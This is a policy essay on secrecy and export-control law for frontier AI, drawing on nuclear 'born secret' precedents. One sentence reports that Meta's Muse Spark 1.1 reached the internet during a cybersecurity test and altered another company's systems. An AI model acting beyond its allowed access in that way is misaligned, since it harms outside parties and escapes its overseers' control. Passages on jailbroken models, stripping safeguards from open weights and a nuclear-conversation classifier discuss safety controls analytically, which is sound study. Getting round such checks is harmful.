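The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. Conner also asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could prevent the UK's AI Security Institute from testing American models before release. That testing is one of the few outside checks on them.

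Developers may not learn much either. Under the order, officials share the results of the classified tests with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A laboratory could learn that its model is covered without learning which ability caused it to be covered. Most laboratory staff have no security clearance, as the critic quoted earlier complained, so the people best placed to find a mistake in the tests might not be allowed to see them.

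It makes sense to keep the questions on a hacking test secret, because published questions would show attackers what to try and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure, since the government could publish the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the grounds for delaying a release without revealing any test questions. Mayer Brown suggests another route, in which Commerce would identify the technical features that worry it and list them in a public, temporary category of export controls. Every developer would then know in advance when it needed a licence.

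The Diffusion Rule was much less vague because it used a training compute threshold, as the EU AI Act does, but it would also have treated a harmless model above that threshold as a controlled item. The June letter targeted a specific danger, so it could have been more accurate, but it included no test that others could apply, and another company with a jailbroken model could not have worked out whether it would receive a similar letter.

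### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when the letter arrived, so many people suspected retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

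That ruling was about a different department and a different measure, and some of the evidence suggests that Commerce was not pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The government also delayed a launch by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Amazon did raise the alarm, it had little obvious reason to invent a problem, because it was a major investor in Anthropic. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report about Amazon, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call."

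The episode shows how easily an administration could use export controls to punish a critic, though it does not show that this administration did so. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a product because the president's family has invested in a competitor. Under an unpublished framework with a private list of trusted partners, the public might never find out. The companies would have good commercial reasons to stay quiet, since they need the same officials to approve their next model.

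### Leaving open weights out

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, August 2026). If that is right, the government reviews models that their owners can withdraw, but not American open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) traces the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models because they suspected Chinese companies of distilling American ones. The campaign defended open models in general, and in MacCarthy's view it "overshot its mark". He agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they should still undergo a safety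 review. As with the Microsoft letter, Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to examine the campaign's arguments closely.

One argument for the exemption is that a healthy mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread widely. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes this case and recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs.

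Another argument is that if the United States slowed the release of its own open models, foreign developers might build on Chinese ones instead. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) contends that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold around the world. A company gives away the weights, sells related services, and ends up with customers who depend on it. This is a good reason to keep American open models competitive, but a weaker reason to skip a 30-day review, which is a short delay for a model that people may use for years.

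Supporters of the exemption also say that reviewing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but the owner of a closed model can notice the abuse and stop it. A better reply is that reviewers should strip out the safeguards themselves before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

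MacCarthy's most persuasive example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported exemption, publishing them could let the newer model avoid government review, even though Meta could not recall it afterward. If the review is worth having, models that can't be recalled need it more than closed ones do.

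A review would matter only if the government could act on a bad result, and many people doubt that it could keep a dangerous model out of circulation. MacCarthy points out that most users get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would therefore deter ordinary companies and many criminals. It would do much less to stop a foreign government with its own data centres, and he concedes that this part of the problem needs international cooperation.

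### What export controls can still do about open weights

Khawam reached a similar view in September, writing that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints."

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Diffusion Rule would have also limited rented computing power. Buyers who used its exception for chips in allied countries would have had to certify that they would not rent certain outsiders enough capacity to train a controlled model. Hardware controls make it slower and more expensive to train a frontier model or run one for millions of people. They do far less to stop a small group from running a published model for a few weeks.

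Commerce could also try to act before publication, when only the developer has the weights, by sending an is-informed letter to a company about to post a dangerous model. The company would argue that export law exempts published material, and Commerce would reply that the model had not yet been published. Nobody has tested that argument, and a company could avoid the dispute by publishing before a letter arrived. It would be much clearer to write an exception to the publication exemption into the regulations in advance, like the one for gun files.

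China is considering its own controls. Its October 2026 draft, reported by AsiaOne, would not restrict API access, so its coverage of remote use is similar to the Diffusion Rule's and narrower than the June letter's. The draft does cover "overseas deployment." If that includes posting weights for foreigners to download, China would be controlling the kind of release that American law exempts.

That would weaken the argument that American restrictions just give the market to Chinese open models. It would also matter to the many companies and governments that build on Chinese weights because they want AI that no foreign supplier can switch off, a concern that CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses as AI sovereignty. These users could keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get newer ones.

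## How the law of nuclear secrets makes information secret from birth

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about how to build a nuclear weapon is "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as anyone produces it, without any official having to act. Export law can restrict an AI model only after an official writes a rule or signs a letter. Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that Congress has never controlled information on any other subject so strictly.

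### The first nuclear secrets

Physicists began withholding nuclear research before any law required it. In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard tried to get colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject because he feared Nazi Germany would use their results to build a bomb. He failed at first, partly because he had trouble communicating with the French team. The US government did not want to censor the research itself, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

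That June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began reviewing papers on nuclear fission before publication. Sensitive papers went to a few researchers. Journals would eventually print them with their original dates, so the authors would not lose credit.

One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. This is good evidence that keeping a scientific finding secret can hold back an enemy. But the physicists withheld their work voluntarily, in a field with few researchers, most of whom feared the same government and had nothing to sell.

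### What Congress made secret

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress could not find a workable line between the two, and while deliberating, it learned of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended up controlling nearly all information of both kinds, and it created a category called Restricted Data.

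Congress replaced the law in 1954, mainly because American companies wanted to build power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The 1954 Act is still in force. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium
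- the use of that material to produce energy

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, who owns it or whether anyone stamped it secret.

The 1954 Act also changed the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, officials could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Read strictly, that test barred the release of almost anything useful. The current test, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, allows officials to publish data if they can do so "without undue risk", so they can accept some danger in return for a benefit. The law does not define how much risk is undue. It also requires continuous review of what is still secret.

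### How officials apply it

The Atomic Energy Commission originally ran the system, and the Energy Department has run it since 1977. Under the department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the director of the Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data, and a more senior official, the director of environment, health, safety and security, decides whether to declassify it. If the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any disagreement.

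New information that fits the law's definition, such as a new idea for a bomb, is presumed secret until the Energy Department makes a decision about it, so it stays secret if the department does nothing. Ordinary military or diplomatic information, by contrast, is not classified until an official decides that it qualifies under an executive order.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists the factors the official considers. They include whether the information would help a hostile country or a terrorist group obtain a weapon, which favours secrecy, and its value to public debate or economic growth, which favours release. The official must also ask whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility. If there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy, the official must not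 classify the information.

That last rule is generous, but its legal basis is uncertain. Quist, commenting on an earlier version, doubted that the Act gives officials this discretion. If Congress has already made a fact secret, an official can only decide whether to release it.

The department makes the system more predictable by publishing lists of what it presumes to be secret or open. It presumes that detailed weapon designs are secret, even after the weapons are retired. It presumes that basic physics and most information about civilian power reactors are open, but it does not presume this of uranium enrichment technology. Outsiders can learn a lot about which subjects are risky from these lists, but the detailed classification guides that officials use are available only to people who need them for their work, even when the guides are unclassified.

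A nuclear secret remains legally secret after it leaks. The department may consider declassifying leaked information if the source seems authoritative, but it doesn't have to. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or correct anything about it that they see in print. The rule is sensible because a weapons designer who issued a denial would be telling other countries which published designs to ignore. But it also keeps the best-informed people out of any public argument about whether the secret still matters.

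### Penalties and injunctions

The penalties depend on the person's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who has "reason to believe" that the data will be used to do either faces up to ten years and a fine of up to $50,000. The second offence does not require bad intentions, so a pacifist who publishes a bomb design to encourage disarmament could commit it.

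The government can act before anything is published. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, if the department judges that someone is about to break the law, the attorney general can ask a court to forbid it. Such an injunction against a publisher is a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, and American courts are deeply suspicious of these orders.

### The H-bomb article

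The government has used this power against a private publisher once. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-leaning monthly in Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about government secrecy. Morland had taken a few undergraduate science courses and served in the Air Force. He spent about six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing Energy Department officials, and from this figured out how he thought a hydrogen bomb worked. His editors wanted to show that secrecy kept the American public out of the debate about nuclear weapons but didn't stop other governments from getting the bomb.

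The magazine sent a draft to several reviewers, among them four physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory that did not work on weapons. The four later recalled in *Born Secret*, their book about the case (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), that the draft contained serious technical errors and none of the numbers needed to make a bomb work. It also contained a couple of ideas that were new to them. They believed that any well-qualified research team would think of those ideas, and that a country starting from the article would still need to spend billions of dollars. Most of them saw no harm in publication, but George Stanford worried that making the bomb seem less mysterious might encourage somebody to start work on one.

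George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received another reviewer's copy. He urged the editors not to print the article and, when they refused, gave it to the Energy Department. The editors then sent the department their own copy and asked it to check the facts. Officials answered that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8, 1979.

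The government conceded that some of Morland's information was already public, but argued that he had combined concepts nobody had published together and that the result was more dangerous than the separate pieces. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, swore in an affidavit that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons. He did not believe that scientists outside the government's programme knew it. Experts for the defence replied that the material was public or easy to deduce. One of them, Theodore Postol of the Argonne group, relied partly on an old article by Bethe.

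### How the judge decided

Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in late March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), he accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a large scientific staff. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys."

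Warren took the argument from combination seriously because he had seen how much a skilled person could do with public material. The British physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He also cited a French team in the 1930s that had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction. The mistake seems elementary now, but no physicist noticed it for about a year, so even a simple idea can save a competitor a lot of time.

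Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing publication might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A later court could correct only the first mistake. He called this the "disparity of risk".

The same asymmetry makes open-weight release the hard case for AI. But if judges consider only the size of the worst outcome, Warren's argument would let an official win any case by describing a terrible enough disaster. Warren had found that the article might speed up another country's weapons programme, which is bad but far short of annihilation, and he never estimated how likely annihilation was.

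Warren also wrote that the case before him differed from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those papers were historical, he wrote, and publishing them threatened little more than embarrassment. Congress had passed a specific statute against disclosing nuclear data, and he found it neither vague nor too broad.

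The editor, Erwin Knoll, had sworn that publication would benefit the United States, but this did not help him. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”*, an essay on applying the Act to AI, observe that Warren seems to have inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. If other courts did the same, that requirement would protect hardly anyone, because an honest and reasonable disagreement about the danger would be no defence.

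Warren considered appointing experts but decided they would only add more opinions. He tried to avoid an injunction by proposing a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included about half of America's Nobel laureates, had urged an out-of-court settlement. The two sides did not agree to mediation, so Warren issued the injunction.

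### How the secret got out

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He wrote an opinion, but it was classified and the defendants could not read it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Meanwhile, physicists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the supposed secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published Hansen's letter, and several others threatened to.

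The government gave up the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it in a one-word entry on October 1, 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November, after a delay of about half a year.

Warren, the trial judge, found only that the government would probably win, and he stopped publication while the case continued. No appeals court reviewed his reasoning, and other courts are free to ignore it. He also wrote that he would have granted the injunction without the Act because the harm was so direct and irreparable. His decision therefore did not depend on Congress having made the information secret. The case is still often cited as if it upheld the born-secret doctrine.

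The order failed mainly because it bound only one magazine, while other people could reach the same result from public sources. It did delay publication by six months. Warren thought such delays could be valuable, but nobody has identified a country whose weapons programme this one slowed.

### Students, companies and other private inventors

The Act makes no exception for people who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Quist points out the odd consequence that someone could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it because they lack a security clearance.

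John Aristotle Phillips came close to that position in 1976, when, as a Princeton undergraduate, he designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He called himself a below-average physics student and wanted to show that the government should guard its plutonium better. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips made a good case for controlling plutonium, but his design also suggests that secrecy gives little protection once an average student can reproduce the secret.

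The clearest example of private work becoming Restricted Data is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing the method since 1992, and an American company, USEC, bought the rights to develop it in 1996. In June 2001 the energy secretary classified certain elements of the process. The public notice in the Federal Register (2001) briefly described the project's history but did not specify which elements were now secret or why.

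A 1998 rule required the secretary to publish that notice. Public interest groups had criticised the idea of privately generated Restricted Data, as Secrecy News (2001) recounts, and the department promised in response that only the secretary or deputy secretary would classify private work. They must do so in writing and notify the public. The department first used the rule for SILEX. An official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision.

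This is a real safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act. Under the rule, a private inventor's work becomes Restricted Data when the secretary signs a document, whereas the Act treats it as Restricted Data from the start. An inventor who has heard nothing from the department cannot be sure which applies.

The Department of Energy could also withdraw the safeguard without asking Congress. In May it issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule under which many of its regulations, including this one, would expire unless it renewed them. The deadline for the classification rules was five years. The department withdrew the May rule on July 9 after receiving adverse comments, but a companion proposal with the same aim could still go ahead, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulations lapsed, the Act and its criminal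 penalties would remain.

The government has rarely confronted private researchers or publishers. Apart from Phillips's case, the known examples come mostly from Quist.

| When | Who | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | *Scientific American* | Asked for cuts to an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb | The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies |
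| 1960s | Four companies studying gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium | Asked them to stop | They stopped |
| 1976 | John Aristotle Phillips | Reportedly classified his bomb design | No lawsuit |
| 1979 | *The Progressive* | Sued to prevent publication | An injunction, then publication |
| 2001 | The owners of SILEX | Classified parts of the process | The owners accepted it |

Quist counts *The Progressive* as the only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. One such lawsuit since 1946 could mean that officials use the Act with restraint, or that people usually comply when asked because refusal might lead to ten years in prison. The count also leaves out anyone who dropped a line of research on a lawyer's advice.

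### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application if publication would be "detrimental to national security". The head of an interested agency, often part of the military, makes that judgment, and the patent commissioner must then issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The order blocks both the patent and its publication.

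The Invention Secrecy Act is milder than the Atomic Energy Act. An invention becomes secret only when an official orders it. The order lasts for a year unless the government renews it, and the inventor can claim compensation. An inventor who never applies for a patent avoids the process.

The yearly limit means little in practice because the government renews most orders, as the Federation of American Scientists reports in *Invention Secrecy 2017*. The federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* shows 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The government imposed 356 new orders in 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. It rescinded none in 2021. A video, *Your patent sucks*, puts the number in force at 6,543 in fiscal 2025.

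Most of these orders cover inventions by government employees or contractors, who would expect some secrecy. Others fall on private inventors who had no warning that their work might be sensitive, which Nestor (2026) criticizes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. The patent office calls these "John Doe" orders. It imposed 39 in 2017 and, according to the video, 18 in fiscal 2025. In 2013 the Federation of American Scientists thought such orders were vulnerable to a free-speech challenge but knew of no inventor who had brought one. It also called the published totals "opaque and unrevealing", which is fair, because they don't show whether any of the orders prevented harm.

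### The cryptographers' compromise

Cryptographers and the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, tried a voluntary system instead. The agency had once been almost alone in the field, but in the 1970s university researchers began publishing powerful new methods of encryption. In 1977 an agency employee warned a professional society that presenting such work at international meetings might break export law. The next year the patent office put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after an outcry.

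The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then called for talks, and the American Council on Education, a universities' association, assembled a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or ask that a paper stay private, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought researchers should accept no such restraint.

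This arrangement resembled Breit's committee of 1940, but Breit was a physicist reviewing other physicists' work. The cryptographers were sending theirs to an agency whose job was to read other people's messages, and which might therefore prefer weak codes. Because authors made the final decision, a mistaken or self-interested request could do only limited damage, but the system also could not stop an author determined to publish something dangerous.

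### Secrets that last too long

Officials have an incentive to keep information secret for too long. People will blame them if they release something harmful, but hardly anyone notices when they keep a harmless document secret. The born-secret rule strengthens this incentive by making secrecy continue by default. Some other classified documents are automatically declassified on a set date, but the department's rules forbid this for Restricted Data. The department does review its classification guides at least every five years.

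DeVolpi and colleagues argue that keeping a 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb secret mainly prevented Americans from debating one of the most important decisions their government ever made. In the report, written that October, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against building the bomb. James Conant and others thought the country should never produce it, and Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light." The report stayed secret until 1974, though the Soviet Union had built its own hydrogen bomb in the meantime.

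The Argonne letter is a smaller and more absurd example, since the department classified a list of things that anyone could read in a library. If a combination of public facts can be secret, as the government argued, so can a reading list. But that theory, applied consistently, lets officials classify almost any good summary of the subject.

These examples come from critics, and they don't show how much of today's Restricted Data is kept secret unnecessarily, which no one could judge without reading it. Supporters of the system can point out that few countries have obtained the most powerful weapons. Warren noted in 1979 that only five had the hydrogen bomb, although the United States had first exploded one about 26 years earlier.

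That is a reasonable reply, but secrecy may deserve only part of the credit. A hydrogen bomb also requires rare materials, large factories and a lot of money, all of which governments can watch for. DeVolpi and colleagues add that most small countries would have little military use for one, because a simpler atomic bomb is destructive enough. Morland's article has been public for decades without a rush of new hydrogen bombs, which suggests that the general idea was never the main obstacle. Detailed designs, with the numbers Morland lacked, are probably worth protecting much more carefully.

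### Testing the system from outside

The blueprint of a warhead is clearly Restricted Data under the Act. People disagree much more about the Act's outer limits, since "all data concerning" weapons could include a student's term paper, and about whether a release would create "undue" risk. Warren held that the statute was not vague, yet after reading the affidavits he wrote that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the case. A standard that allows such disagreement is close to vague by definition, at least when applied to new combinations of old facts.

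The department's rules forbid officials to classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. AI laboratories' safety frameworks would benefit from a similar ban. But the department largely enforces these rules itself, and security motives are hard to separate from the forbidden ones. When the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research in the 1960s, it had good reason to fear the spread of a technology that can make bomb fuel. But it also ran the country's uranium enrichment plants, so the companies were potential competitors.

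Appeals also stay inside the department. Someone with access to Restricted Data can formally challenge its classification. They are owed a response within 60 days and are protected from retaliation. The challenge can go from the Office of Classification to the official above it, whose decision is final. A member of the public can only propose that the department declassify something, and has to describe the information without having seen it.

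Courts offer a better but incomplete check. In the *Progressive* case the government had to present evidence to a judge, and the department granted security clearances to two of the Argonne physicists so that they could examine the secret material and dispute it for the defence. The public still had to take Judge Warren's conclusions largely on trust until the newspapers printed what he had tried to keep secret.

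## Extending secrecy law to AI, and what courts would require

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. It makes no exception for nuclear weapons data that a computer produces or stores. A developer that published the weights of a model able to explain how to build a nuclear bomb might therefore commit a federal crime. But the Act covers only nuclear information, so Congress would have to pass a new law to impose the same secrecy on research into hacking or biology models.

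### Could published weights already be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's weights may be born secret if they contain nuclear secrets that the public could retrieve. The secrecy might cover the whole model or only the weights responsible for that information. If the owner can stop the model from outputting the secrets, the law might treat only the outputs as secret, and not the weights. The law would then treat hosted models differently from open-weight models, which are extremely difficult to filter.

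The argument is strongest for a model that has memorised a secret. If a leaked warhead design was in the training data and the model can reproduce it, the weights contain the design much as a compressed file contains a document. It would be odd if a developer could legally publish the design just because it had become harder to read.

A model that works out a design from ordinary physics is a harder case. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student who designed a bomb in 1976, may have created Restricted Data when he wrote his design down, but his physics education was not secret beforehand. By the same reasoning, a model that can derive a design creates the secret only when it answers. Zhang and Henderson ask when an AI research system's synthesis of public information becomes "born classified." The question matters more as models get better at reasoning, because deleting leaked documents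 from the training data would not stop a model from deriving a design from physics, and deleting the physics would ruin the model.

Filtering a model's answers also doesn't change what its weights contain. If the information in them is secret from the moment training puts it there, a company that kept the weights on its own servers would still hold Restricted Data, and most of its staff have no security clearance. The filter affects only whether the company communicates the secret to its customers. That is a good reason to treat publishing the weights more severely than hosting them, but the company holds the same secret either way. Zhang and Henderson also describe safeguards added after training as "fairly porous", so a filtered model might still reveal the secret.

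A conviction also depends on the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own warnings could show that it had "reason to believe" someone would use the data to harm the United States. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to models posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could quote that sentence in court. This would be perverse, because a company that tested its models and warned the public would be easier to convict than one that did no testing.

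If the Atomic Energy Act applies to AI, states could lose some of their power to regulate it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable if their models caused mass casualties through nuclear or other weapons. The Act has no clause preserving state rules on nuclear information, so Zhang and Henderson think a court might decide that only the federal government can regulate it. States could still regulate what models reveal about viruses or computer networks without conflicting with the Act.

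### How a developer could find out

A developer that wants to obey the Act first has to find out whether its model can output any secrets. It could prompt the model for a bomb design, but the experts who would recognise a correct design are not allowed to confirm it. If the design were correct, the developer might also have created Restricted Data by running the test.

The Department of Energy publishes a booklet of key words, sites, contractors and early names from the nuclear programme to help government staff spot documents that might contain Restricted Data. A developer could use it to find a model's answers on sensitive subjects, but not to tell a working design from a wrong one stated confidently.

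The government can also start the inquiry. Zhang and Henderson say the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs. They prefer published thresholds and a clear process open to every developer over private conversations with officials, which may work for a handful of large laboratories but not for small ones.

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic and the agency then built a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless, and announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

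Neither side could show the other everything, since the agency had to protect secrets and the company had to protect its users' data. According to Anthropic, the agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. Officials checked the resulting labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

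In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. For all three figures to hold, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. That share is far higher than in ordinary use, where most people who mention nuclear weapons are students or have been reading the news. A classifier that makes no mistakes on a small set of harmless prompts could still raise many false alarms across millions of conversations.

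When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other leading developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

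The classifier is a useful safeguard for a hosted model, but it looks for conversations that resemble weapons development and doesn't settle the legal question of whether an answer is Restricted Data. The year of secure testing would be more useful to a developer planning an open-weight release, because the agency's experts can recognize a correct answer. They could test a model before publication and tell the developer whether they found a problem, even if they couldn't explain it.

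### A secrecy law for AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a much broader idea, a law that would let government agencies classify sensitive AI research even when private companies or universities carry it out. It pairs this with a licensing system for models. Mark and Scher both work in AI safety and consider both policies sound, so their paper is partly a guide to getting such laws past the courts, though it takes the obstacles seriously. A note published with *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) calls the analysis "a starting point for future work, rather than the final word".

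Two other proposals suggest how such a law might work. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the born-secret doctrine as its precedent. It would restrict research on AI algorithms and on more efficient chips but allow work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Officials could revise what is restricted as conditions changed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk researchers and organisations submit their results to an authority before publishing them.

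The boundary between general AI research and its applications would be hard to draw. In 1946, Congress failed to separate basic nuclear science from its technical use. AI has the same problem, because a better way to train a model that designs drugs may also be a better way to train a chatbot. If officials read the exception for applications generously, researchers could publish a lot of general progress under it, but if they read it narrowly, much of medicine would need their permission.

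AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect whether secrecy would work.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large plants to make | Advanced chips, which many people can rent |
| Number of researchers | Few when secrecy began, and many knew each other | Thousands, in companies and universities around the world |
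| Commercial use | None when secrecy began, with power stations later | Products already on sale, with over $100 billion of private investment in 2024 |
| Foreign sources | No other country had the bomb until 1949 | Chinese laboratories publish models close to the best American ones |

Mark and Scher emphasize the scarce materials needed to build a bomb. AI developers face lower barriers, and better algorithms may eventually let them train powerful models without huge data centres. This makes secrecy about AI methods more valuable, because fewer other obstacles prevent misuse. It also makes secrecy harder to keep, because more people can test an idea and reach the same result. Mark and Scher accept that enforcement would be very difficult, and point to Jack Teixeira, a National Guardsman who pleaded guilty to leaking top secret documents that ended up on Discord, a chat service.

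The number of researchers is an even bigger problem. Gregory Breit's wartime committee had only a small field to review. In August 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the government to help build tools to slow AI development. They were presumably a small part of the workforce that a secrecy law would have to cover, though their support for the statement suggests that many in that workforce would welcome some restraint.

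AI companies already keep their best training methods from competitors, so a secrecy law would change least at the laboratories with the most dangerous knowledge. It would mainly restrict universities and open developers, which publish their work. A large company might welcome a law that made it a crime for others to publish methods the company keeps secret.

The most serious objection may be that an American secrecy law cannot stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from publishing a training method. The Corson panel saw little point in restricting technology that was available elsewhere. The draft treaty tries to solve this by binding many countries at once. Until those countries agree, a secrecy law for AI methods would delay Americans more than anyone else.

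Secrecy works better for model weights than for ideas. Another team may discover the same training method independently, but it will not produce the same weights, and only the developer has those until they are leaked or released. American courts are also likely to give weights less protection than research papers, so the government could probably restrict weights more easily.

### What a court would ask before stopping a paper

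The first legal question is whether the government has the power to act. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no current statute lets an agency classify AI research generally. They are also sceptical of relying on the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for an earlier order on AI, because Congress wrote that law mainly to secure supplies, not to restrict publication.

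If Congress passed a secrecy law, the First Amendment would limit how officials could enforce it. Since *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, the Supreme Court has presumed that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The Court left room for wartime exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships.

The usual test for blocking publication comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Justice Potter Stewart, in an opinion that one colleague joined, wrote that the government had not shown that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It was not enough that the Defense Department had already classified the papers. By the same reasoning, a law that labelled an AI paper secret would not by itself entitle the government to an injunction. Officials would have to prove in court that the particular paper was dangerous.

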